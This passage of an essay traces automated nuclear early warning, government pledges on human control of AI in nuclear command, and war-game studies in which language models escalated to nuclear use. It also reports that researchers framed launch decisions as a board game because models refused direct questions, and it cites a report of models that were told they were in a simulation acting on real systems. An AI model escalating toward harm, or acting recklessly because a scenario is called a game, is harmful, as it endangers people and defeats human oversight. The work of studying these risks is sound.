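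But the fact that none of the four best-known alarms led to war proves very little. If each had a one-in-ten chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war all four times would still be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. The 147 minor alarms are less reassuring than they seem, because nearly all came when nobody expected a war. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that officers would have been jumpier during a serious crisis, or if the Soviets had happened to be testing missiles at the time. He also thinks officials blamed cheap chips and careless technicians to avoid admitting they had designed parts of the system badly.

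Human judgement also gets some credit for decisions that depended on other machines. In 1979 and 1980, officers rejected the computers' warnings because separate radars and satellites showed nothing, much as Wiener's signalman relied on telltales. They were right to check, but almost anyone with those readings would have reached the same conclusion. Petrov had no second instrument to consult, so his case is much better evidence for human judgement, though he thought his decision was something like a coin toss.

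The officers needed time as well as instruments. Blair argues that the safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans came to include launching missiles while an attack was still on its way. Under the older policy, commanders could wait for explosions to confirm an attack. Under the new option, they might have to decide within a few minutes, while a false alarm could still look real.

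Brown did not address what the Soviets might do. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their warning systems and respond with an alert that the Americans would then see. An unnamed official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as America's. Richardson and Schelling had described the same kind of spiral, but driven by rumours rather than sensors.

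The record better supports the second reading, in which human judgement worked, but only narrowly. Wiener was right to worry about the time-scale mismatch, but the record doesn't test his argument about learning, because none of these systems learned. SAGE, the NORAD computers and Perimeter all followed rules that people had written and that programmers had to change by hand. That made mistakes easier to correct, as with the false alarm caused by the moon. A warning system that changed its own rules might become better at recognizing missiles, but its officers could no longer be sure that it would respond to the same signals the way it had a month earlier.

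### Promises about AI, 2024–2026

Some strategists want to automate more of the decision. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the magazine *War on the Rocks* that the United States needed its own "dead hand", an automatic response system using AI, because newer weapons would leave a president too little time. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, strongly supported military AI but made an exception for nuclear command.

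Governments have mostly sided with Shanahan, at least in public. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom promise human control and involvement in everything critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, wording very similar to that of the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022. In October 2026 an Indian delegate told a United Nations committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that AI in nuclear command raised "real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

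In November 1979 people controlled the decision throughout, but a computer showed them an attack that was not happening. A promise that covers only the decision would not have prevented this. It would arguably allow Perimeter too, since a few officers in a bunker make the final choice. The French and British formula is better because it also covers the information that reaches the leader, but "involvement" could still mean an officer who accepts what a screen shows.

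In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that Mexico proposed, went further by demanding human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that AI would not start decisions about nuclear use by itself, and to explain how they would put this into practice.

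The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it, as RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) points out. At the committee stage, the opponents included Israel, North Korea and France, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, although the resolution took note of France's own policy. The United States and Russia also voted no. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a general objection to global rules for AI. A government may also accept the principle but not want outsiders asking how its most secret computers work.

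At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This could be more useful than another declaration. Brezhnev's complaint about the 1979 alarm reached Carter five days after it, which would be too late in a crisis where missiles take half an hour to arrive.

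Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement he described covers more than nuclear weapons but is much vaguer than the 2024 statement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

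On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control, and warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could increase the danger. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference. Speakers at a forum before the conference worried that AI would leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis, according to Karim's *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Whether it would depends on how armed forces use it. An AI system that checked a warning against every other sensor within seconds could give a president more time to think, but commanders could also use the time saved to launch sooner.

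None of these promises includes a way to check it. Inspectors can count missile silos in a satellite photograph, but they can't see how much of a warning report came from software or how carefully an officer read it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start a war or make one worse.

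## Do automated systems escalate conflicts when they are tested?

War games are the main source of scenarios like the ones Liao wanted, because nobody can safely test automated systems in a real crisis. During the Cold War, computers supplied warnings and people made the decisions, but since 2020 researchers have let machines make a much larger share of the decisions in simulated conflicts. The results are directly relevant to Wiener's argument about badly scored games, but much less so to his argument about speed, which only one of these experiments tested.

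### Autonomy as a threat

RAND published that experiment in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues. People played out a conventional conflict with forces that included autonomous systems, and they could choose how much these systems did on their own.

The players turned up the autonomy settings to signal resolve. This presumably showed resolve because it gave up some of the chance to reconsider, but it also removed the pause in which someone might have noticed a mistake. The speed of the systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

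RAND drew these lessons from a single exploratory game, with no numerical score for escalation and no slower version for comparison. The game illustrates how speed could make a conflict worse, but it can't show how likely that is. The machines also existed only in the rules, so they behaved as the designers expected machines to.

### The first language-model studies

With language models, researchers could replace the players as well. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

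Each country had a history and goals loosely based on those of a real country. Besides sending messages, it could take up to three actions a day from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. Rivera and colleagues wrote in the instructions that actions would have real-world consequences, and did not mention a simulation. They started the game from a quiet world, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each version ten times.

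"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" scored actions in a simulated conflict game from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear attacks. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, even when the game began without conflict. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. The simulated countries tended to arm in response to one another, as in Richardson's equations, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

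On this scale, a country would need 30 peace moves to cancel one nuclear attack, which means making only peace moves for ten days. This is a reasonable way to measure danger, but it means a few extreme actions can determine a model's average.

In a second study from 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan, and had language models play it separately. The game had no nuclear options, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The models and the experts agreed on many points, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their choices. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting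 how particular leaders would act.

### Payne's nuclear crises

The best-known recent experiment is *AI Arms and Influence*, by Payne (2026) of King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

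Each turn, each model assessed its opponent, predicted its next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but did not show the models these numbers.

Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side stepped back only a quarter of the time.

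GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In open-ended games, the median of its highest moves was 175, a nuclear alert or similar posturing, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a fixed last turn, the median was 900, beyond a threat of strategic attack, and it won six of eight. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have made it seem much more restrained than it was in the games with deadlines.

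The scoring probably accounts for much of the escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A player who held back against an aggressive opponent therefore lost territory automatically. Nuclear fighting did destroy both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. The game was very close to the one Wiener had warned about, and the models learned from each turn's results what kind of behaviour the scoring rewarded.

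The game also included accidents. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintentional. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the website LessWrong, objects that accidents never made a move milder. Accidents happened 46 times in the 21 games and caused two of the three all-out wars. In one of those two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes, three steps below all-out war. Payne reports the accidents clearly, but elsewhere he cites the same two games as evidence that GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate to all-out war.

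The essay also points out that even the most aggressive model used tactical nuclear weapons or worse in at most 11 per cent of its moves. This is compatible with Payne's 95 per cent of games. An average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 9 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 0.95

Real moves are not independent, but the calculation shows how a fairly uncommon choice can turn up in nearly every game. The figure for whole games is more relevant to a crisis, because a single strike would be a disaster. But that figure depends on how long the designer lets the games run.

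### Does it depend on the instructions?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected to find the same readiness to escalate. They put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a disputed border, and let the models set their own aims and write their own moves. The countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

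This suggests that the goal matters more than the model. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie suggest instead that models learn to escalate from their training text, which contains far more about threats and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they can't decide between the two explanations. Their models could also write any move, while Payne's had to pick from a list.

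Instructions can reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the quiet version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, running each variation ten times. With the original instructions, the average escalation score was 6.37. It fell to 2.76 when they asked the model to write down some thoughts about de-escalation before acting, and to 3.33 when they lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. There were about six nuclear attacks in the original ten runs and none with the de-escalation prompt.

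Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result is encouraging, but the countries still escalated over the 14 days, only more slowly. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so it can't show whether the calmer advice was good. And a sentence in the instructions protects only people who choose to include it, while a government determined to win might write something closer to what League and Dawson told Red.

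Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same goal and compared what they did. Each model advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a game, with instructions to win. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its opponent did not, so a launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing, level or already winning, and ran each combination 30 times. These are the launch rates in English for five of the models:

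| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The goal can't be the whole explanation, because Opus and GPT-5.2 had the same goal, yet when Alpha was level, Opus never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. Opus is also a partial exception to Wiener's rule that a machine ignores anything missing from its score. It gave up a certain victory by not launching in all 60 games where Alpha was not losing, but it launched in 27 of the 30 where Alpha would otherwise have lost.

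Small changes in wording had large effects on Sonnet. When Alpha was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of games in English and in none in Japanese. With English instructions, telling it to write all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while telling it to write the analysis in Japanese gave 37 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, but could not inspect the training data to check.

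Jensen and colleagues asked much plainer questions, with no opponent to beat and no score. They gave eight models 76 descriptions of nuclear crises, with different countries making the decision, and asked each question five times. The models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

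GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies, so it is possible to see how much its behaviour depended on the test.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country through a crisis | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | Every game |
| Touchent, in English | Win against an opponent who can't retaliate | Every run |
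| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses | Under 2% of answers |

The percentages measure different things, and Payne's include moves that accidents made worse, but the contrast is far too large for these differences to matter much. On this evidence, escalation depends heavily on the goal, the deadline and the available moves, and also on the model. The studies can't show whether newer models escalate more or less than those of 2024, because the two groups were tested in different games. AI companies have since released newer versions of most of these models.

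An adviser also needs to be consistent, and the models in Jensen's study often weren't. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The models also chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies.

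### Is it only a game?

People escalate in war games too. In Proud Prophet, a Pentagon game from 1983, the simulated war ended in a nuclear exchange that killed half a billion people, according to the strategist Paul Bracken. But the political scientist Reid Pauly studied other American Cold War games and found senior players very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same game, so we can't conclude from their figures that machines are more dangerous than people. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by John Emery, which found that heavily computerized games were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Emery thought this might be because the computers left out harms that were hard to count.

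League and Dawson add that games push players to act. A player who does nothing wastes a turn, whereas a government in a real crisis can spend days doing very little.

The referee of a war game can also cause escalation. In Rivera's game, for example, a model wrote the daily summary of events. If it described a routine naval exercise as a provocation, the countries would respond as if it were one. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls this "escalation-through-adjudication" and argues that no war game run by language models should influence military plans without a safety case that outsiders can check. Matlin thinks such games are best used for now to find faults in the AI systems that might advise commanders, rather than to learn about war.

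A more basic doubt is whether the models would make the same choices if the decisions were real. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because some models, particularly Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Destroying a country in a board game does not make a person dangerous, and perhaps the same is true of a model. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by telling the models that the consequences were real, but had no way of knowing whether this made any difference.

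This defence works only if a model can tell a game from reality. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, describes cases in which models that had been told they were in a simulation acted on real computer systems. This was the reverse of the 1979 error, when officers at NORAD mistook a training scenario for a real attack. A model that is reckless only in games is therefore still a risk to whoever connects it to real equipment.

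### Flash wars

None of the language-model games tested Wiener's worry about speed, because the players took turns and each turn began only after every model had finished the last one. The fear that two automated forces might react to each other faster than people can follow comes mainly from an analogy with the stock market. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, asked in an interview with 80,000 Hours whether there could be a "flash war" like the flash crashes in share prices.

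The original flash crash happened on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 600 points in five minutes, on top of an earlier fall, and regained most of that in the next twenty. American regulators traced the start to an investment fund's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, its target rose from 900 to 2,700.

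High-speed trading programs bought some of these contracts and quickly sold them on, largely to one another. This raised the volume of trading, so the fund's program sold even faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Economists still disagree about how much the fund was to blame. But each program was following a fairly sensible rule, and positive feedback between them produced a result no one had intended.

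Two armed forces could get into a similar loop. Suppose each side's drones move closer whenever the other's do, and fire if an enemy drone comes within a certain distance. Each rule might look defensive to the people who wrote it, yet together they could start a battle. Rival armed forces also have less chance than traders to discover such problems early, since they keep their programs secret and rarely meet in combat. According to the Center for a New American Security (2021), where Scharre works, Chinese writers have called the point at which combat outpaces human control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". The center warned that people could lose control over escalation and find it much harder to end a war.

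The comparison partly fails, though, because a trade takes a fraction of a second, while weapons have to travel. In 14 seconds a ship moving at 30 knots covers about 200 metres, and a missile flying at 900 metres a second covers less than 13 kilometres. Two computers could exchange hundreds of decisions in that time, but most of their weapons would not have arrived. A flash war is therefore more plausible in cyberspace, or between forces that are already very close together, than across an ocean. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) is more sceptical, and jokes that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". It points out that computers have so far left armed forces with more coordination problems and drawn-out wars.

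Markets also have ways of recovering that wars lack. When a share price falls far too low, people have a reason to buy, which pushes it back up. After the crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices, but nobody can undo a missile strike.

The most important difference is that a market has an operator with authority over everyone in it. At the end of those 14 seconds, the exchange automatically stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds, which was long enough for the price to steady and begin to recover. Two countries at war have no such operator. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania argues that without a way to halt all sides at once, keeping people involved may only delay escalation. A commander who stops his machines while the enemy's are still firing may lose them, so each side has a reason to wait for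 the other to stop first.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. It could help them stop fighting at the same time, but only if the fighting lasted long enough for officials to talk. A halt that worked within seconds would have to be built into both countries' machines beforehand, and each government would have to trust that the other had not removed it.

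## Did the early warnings shape the later campaign against autonomous weapons?

Richardson, Schelling and Wiener had described most of what would make a flash war dangerous long before anyone campaigned against autonomous weapons. The campaigners may have got their arguments from these three, but people often reach the same idea separately, as Wiener and Kolmogorov did with the mathematics of prediction. A citation, a personal connection or a campaigner's own account of where an idea came from would be better evidence of influence. There is some evidence of this kind for Wiener, but it has long gaps.

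### Wiener in the newspapers

Wiener's 1959 lecture in Chicago made headlines, according to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old fears of new technology. Reporters called him a new and better-educated Samuel Butler. Butler was an English novelist who predicted in the 1860s that machines would come to rule people.

Ten years earlier, Wiener had nearly reached a much larger audience. In 1949 an editor at The New York Times asked him to describe "the ultimate machine age". The editor rejected two drafts, then asked for another copy of the first to combine the two, and Wiener declined. This was the unpublished essay in which he warned of a cruel industrial revolution, and it already contained his argument about wishes. Machines would do what people asked, he wrote, and "not what we ought to ask them to do". The newspaper printed excerpts in 2013, too late to influence the campaigns of the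 1980s.

In February 1964, a month before Wiener died, U.S. News & World Report asked him about computers and military decisions. He said he would be surprised if nobody was considering a learning machine for the "big button", and he mocked the wish to let "Tin Mike" do it. He wanted computers to show leaders what would happen if they pushed the button in many different circumstances, and when not to push it. The magazine also quoted Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT. He compared trying to stop computers to trying to stop a river from reaching the sea, and said people should build dams and waterworks instead.

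A well-informed American of the 1960s could easily have known Wiener's argument, but that doesn't show that anyone who campaigned against autonomous weapons forty years later had heard of it.

### Weizenbaum and the programs nobody understood

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA on the computer system that Fano's project ran. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions, and Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985) reports that this reaction moved him to write his best-selling book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

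Weizenbaum drew most clearly on Wiener in an earlier *Science* article, *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). He called Wiener's 1960 article "remarkably prescient" and quoted its warning that people might understand a machine only long after it had finished its task. He thought this had already happened with the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and with the Pentagon's war games.

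Weizenbaum compared the military programs with Mathlab, an applied mathematics program whose answers could be checked against a mathematical theory. The military programs had no such theory behind them. Teams of programmers had patched them together over many years. By the time the programs came into use, most of the original programmers had left and nobody could explain how a whole program worked.

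As a result, people made decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly. They also could not change the rules much, because a large change to a program that nobody understands will probably break it. Weizenbaum thought that responsibility had "altogether evaporated". When he was a boy and his father settled an argument by saying "it is written", he could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree. He could not do this with a giant program that had no author in any useful sense.

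Weizenbaum stretched Wiener's argument a good deal. Wiener was mainly concerned with machines that learned and acted faster than people could follow. The programs Weizenbaum described were incomprehensible because they were huge and old, and a slow program that never learned could have the same fault. But the extension made the argument more useful, since it covered software that armed forces actually had. Weizenbaum also cited a recent programming error that had destroyed 117 weather balloons at once in September 1971, and he warned that a similar error in a military system could launch nuclear missiles.

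Weizenbaum's 1976 book developed the argument in a chapter on incomprehensible programs and reached many more readers. But ELIZA had prompted the book, and much of it is about which human tasks people should never give to computers. A later critic who learned from Weizenbaum might have absorbed very little of Wiener's thinking.

### Computer scientists against Star Wars

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in 1981 as a group of computer scientists worried about nuclear destruction, according to Finn and DuPont. Recent false alarms had given them good reason to worry. Schaefer, in *‘Launch On Warning’*, describes the shock and outrage when people learned that computer errors had come close to setting off a nuclear war. She was active in a similar group, High Technology Professionals for Peace.

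CPSR soon had two large military programmes to criticize. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a shield against nuclear missiles. The same year, the Pentagon's research agency proposed the Strategic Computing Initiative, which would spend $600 million over five years on AI and other computing for weapons. One of its planned products was a robot vehicle that could scout and attack by itself. Jacky lists articles he wrote about both programmes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*. He believes his 1985 piece in *The Atlantic* was the first in a popular magazine to explain why software would be a serious problem for Star Wars.

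Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, set out the technical case in detail. The missile shield would have to attack missiles within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch, leaving people almost no time to decide anything. A Pentagon study expected the software to need 6 to 10 million lines of code. Even one mistake in every 10,000 lines would mean 1,000 mistakes in 10 million lines. Engineers normally find such mistakes by using a system under real conditions, but for the shield that would have required a nuclear war.

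The director of the programme suggested putting important parts of the shield under automatic control only during a crisis. Borning replied that a crisis was the worst possible time for the shield to go off by accident. His example was the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. Together the reports looked like the start of a war, but the jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

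Borning also asked whether people could put their intentions, including "what we should have intended", into a computer so completely that it would act properly in all circumstances. This is very close to Wiener's question about war games, yet neither Wiener nor Weizenbaum is among the paper's 142 references. Borning was not limiting himself to recent work, since he cited a 1962 book on computers by Edmund Berkeley. He probably reached the question by studying false alarms and unreliable software.

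CPSR knew about Wiener, because it named an award after him in 1987. IEEE SSIT's *Norbert Wiener Award*, a page from the engineering society that later took over the prize, lists David Parnas as the first winner and Weizenbaum as the second. Parnas was a software engineer who had resigned from a panel advising on Star Wars in 1985 and argued publicly that nobody could ever trust the system's software. His resignation resembles Wiener's refusal in 1947, but Parnas had worked for the US Navy and did not object to military research in general. His objection was closer to Amodei's, since both men thought the technology would not work well enough.

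The award honoured the example Wiener set rather than his argument about war games. CPSR (2008) described him as one of the first to examine the social and political consequences of computing, and said he worked hard to make the technology understandable. Later winners included the free software movement and Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, and neither is known for opposing weapons.

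### From missile defence to killer robots

At least one person connects the 1980s campaign with the later one. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people use machines, was a founding member of CPSR and sat on its board from 1982 to 1990. She now belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, according to AI Now Institute's *Lucy Suchman*. In Tech Policy Press' interview *AI and National Security*, she traced her concern with AI weapons to the two Reagan-era programmes, which she encountered during her doctoral research at a Xerox laboratory in California.

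CPSR had turned to autonomous weapons by 26 January 2008, when it held a conference at Stanford Law School. The announcement, *CPSR -- Technology in Wartime Conference* (McIver, 2008), opened by asking how autonomous robots and cyberwarfare would change combat. One panel discussed who would be responsible when robots committed war crimes. Nextgov's *Robots and War Crimes* (2008) reported that robot weapons had already been involved in friendly-fire incidents, including one in South Africa the previous October, when an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers. In the same month as the conference, CPSR gave its Wiener award to one of the speakers, the security expert Bruce Schneier, which linked Wiener's name to the campaign against autonomous weapons, though only through a prize.

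In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for an atrocity committed by an autonomous weapon, including its designer, its commander and the machine itself. The same year, the British roboticist Noel Sharkey warned that robots could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. In 2008 the philosopher Peter Asaro asked whether robots would make leaders more willing to go to war. The three men founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the physicist Jürgen Altmann in 2009.

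Sparrow's argument resembles Wiener's complaint about officials who hide behind a machine, and resembles Weizenbaum's remarks on responsibility even more. But philosophers of war had long asked who is to blame for an atrocity, and Sparrow could have reached his conclusion from their work alone. Asaro is the most likely of the three to have drawn on Wiener, because he had also written about the history of cybernetics. Still, he could have known Wiener's work well and taken his own arguments about robots from somewhere else.

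Human Rights Watch (2012) brought the issue to a much wider public with a 50-page report, *Losing Humanity*. It called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them, because the weapons would lack the human qualities that help protect civilians and because it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the harm they did. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* describes how a coalition coordinated by the organization launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. The movement against landmines is a well-documented ancestor of this campaign. Human Rights Watch had helped found that movement, and Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her part in it, helped launch the new one.

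More than 1,000 AI researchers had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons when it was released at a conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015, and thousands more signed later. They wrote that such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". They argued that the weapons would need no rare materials, so if one major power developed them, others would follow, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and dictators. The signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

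The letter does not mention Wiener. It compares AI researchers with the chemists and biologists who supported bans on chemical and biological weapons, and with the physicists who supported limits on nuclear arms. It warns of an arms race, as Richardson did, but focuses more on who will eventually get the weapons than on how two countries provoke each other.

### Stuart Russell and the 1960 article

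Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the clearest link between Wiener and the campaign. He helped organize the 2015 letter, and in 2017 he appeared in *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt and kill people. He has repeatedly quoted Wiener's 1960 article, including in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

The passage Russell quotes combines Wiener's worries that machines act too fast and too literally. Wiener wrote that if people give a purpose to a machine they can't effectively interrupt, they had better be sure it is "the purpose which we really desire". Russell uses this to argue that AI systems should be uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off.

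Russell makes a different case against autonomous weapons, which *Human Compatible* discusses in a chapter on the misuse of AI. The drones in *Slaughterbots* do exactly what their owners want, and they are dangerous because a few people could afford to launch them in enormous numbers. Completely solving Wiener's problem of misstated purposes would make such a weapon more obedient and possibly more dangerous. Russell's concern about drones is closer to Wiener's earlier warnings about the danger from the people who owned the machines. So even the clearest link is between two people's concerns, and Russell's case about weapons does not depend on the 1960 article.

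From about 2013, other writers on AI risk rediscovered the article and pointed out how closely it matched what people in their own field had already written. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, had published an essay in 2007 about a device that grants wishes literally. Its user asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing the building up. The essay makes the same point as the Monkey's Paw, but the match was noticed only afterwards, which suggests that Yudkowsky and Wiener had the idea independently. Russell may already have known the article, since the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig had covered Wiener's place in the history of AI.

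### Wiener against von Neumann

Steve Heims's *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener* (1980), which Stone (1983) reviewed for the American Mathematical Society, treats the two men as opposite answers to the question of what a scientist owes the public. Their careers after 1945 are good evidence for this, since von Neumann advised on missiles and Wiener refused to help build them. The book came out a year before CPSR began and might have introduced its members to Wiener's example, though nobody seems to have documented this.

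Von Neumann was less complacent than the contrast can make him look. In a 1955 essay for *Fortune*, "Can We Survive Technology?", he wrote that technology was becoming dangerously powerful for a planet of limited size. He saw no cure for progress and put his hope in a long series of small, correct decisions. The two men disagreed more about whom to trust with new weapons than about whether the weapons were dangerous.

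### The calculating enemy

Peter Galison is more interested in Wiener's picture of the enemy than in his conscience. In an interview with Najafi, he contrasts it with two other pictures from the Second World War, the racially despised enemy and the anonymous people beneath a bomber. Wiener's enemy was a cold, rational opponent so merged with his aircraft that only their combined movements mattered. Wiener then described his own side's gunner in the same way, and later people in general. Galison finds a similar cycle in city planning. After American experts studied how to destroy German industry and then walked through the ruins of Hiroshima, planners at home began to map their own cities as targets.

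Galison argued in a 1994 article (as quoted in a reader's notes on Hypothesis) that to understand the cultural meaning of cybernetic devices, we have to trace them back to the wartime view of the pilot as a servomechanism. He was more cautious in 2003. He conceded that Bateson "is not trying to kill people with torpedoes", and that a person who uses a life jacket does not endorse the Nazis who developed life jackets in concentration camps. But he still thought anyone who borrows cybernetics takes on some of its military way of organizing things.

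The best reply to Galison comes from Wiener's later work. In 1960 Wiener criticized strategists for treating an opponent as a perfect calculator. He also distinguished an opponent that merely follows hidden rules, as nature does, from one that bluffs and changes its strategy. Another difficulty for Galison is that other people developed similar ideas about feedback without working on Wiener's predictor.

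Galison's reading fits some modern weapons better than it fits Wiener's warnings. A system that picks out a person because his movements match a pattern relies only on his outward behavior, as the predictor did with the pilot. In 2003, Galison worried that searching everyone's records for hidden enemies would put everyone in the position of a target.

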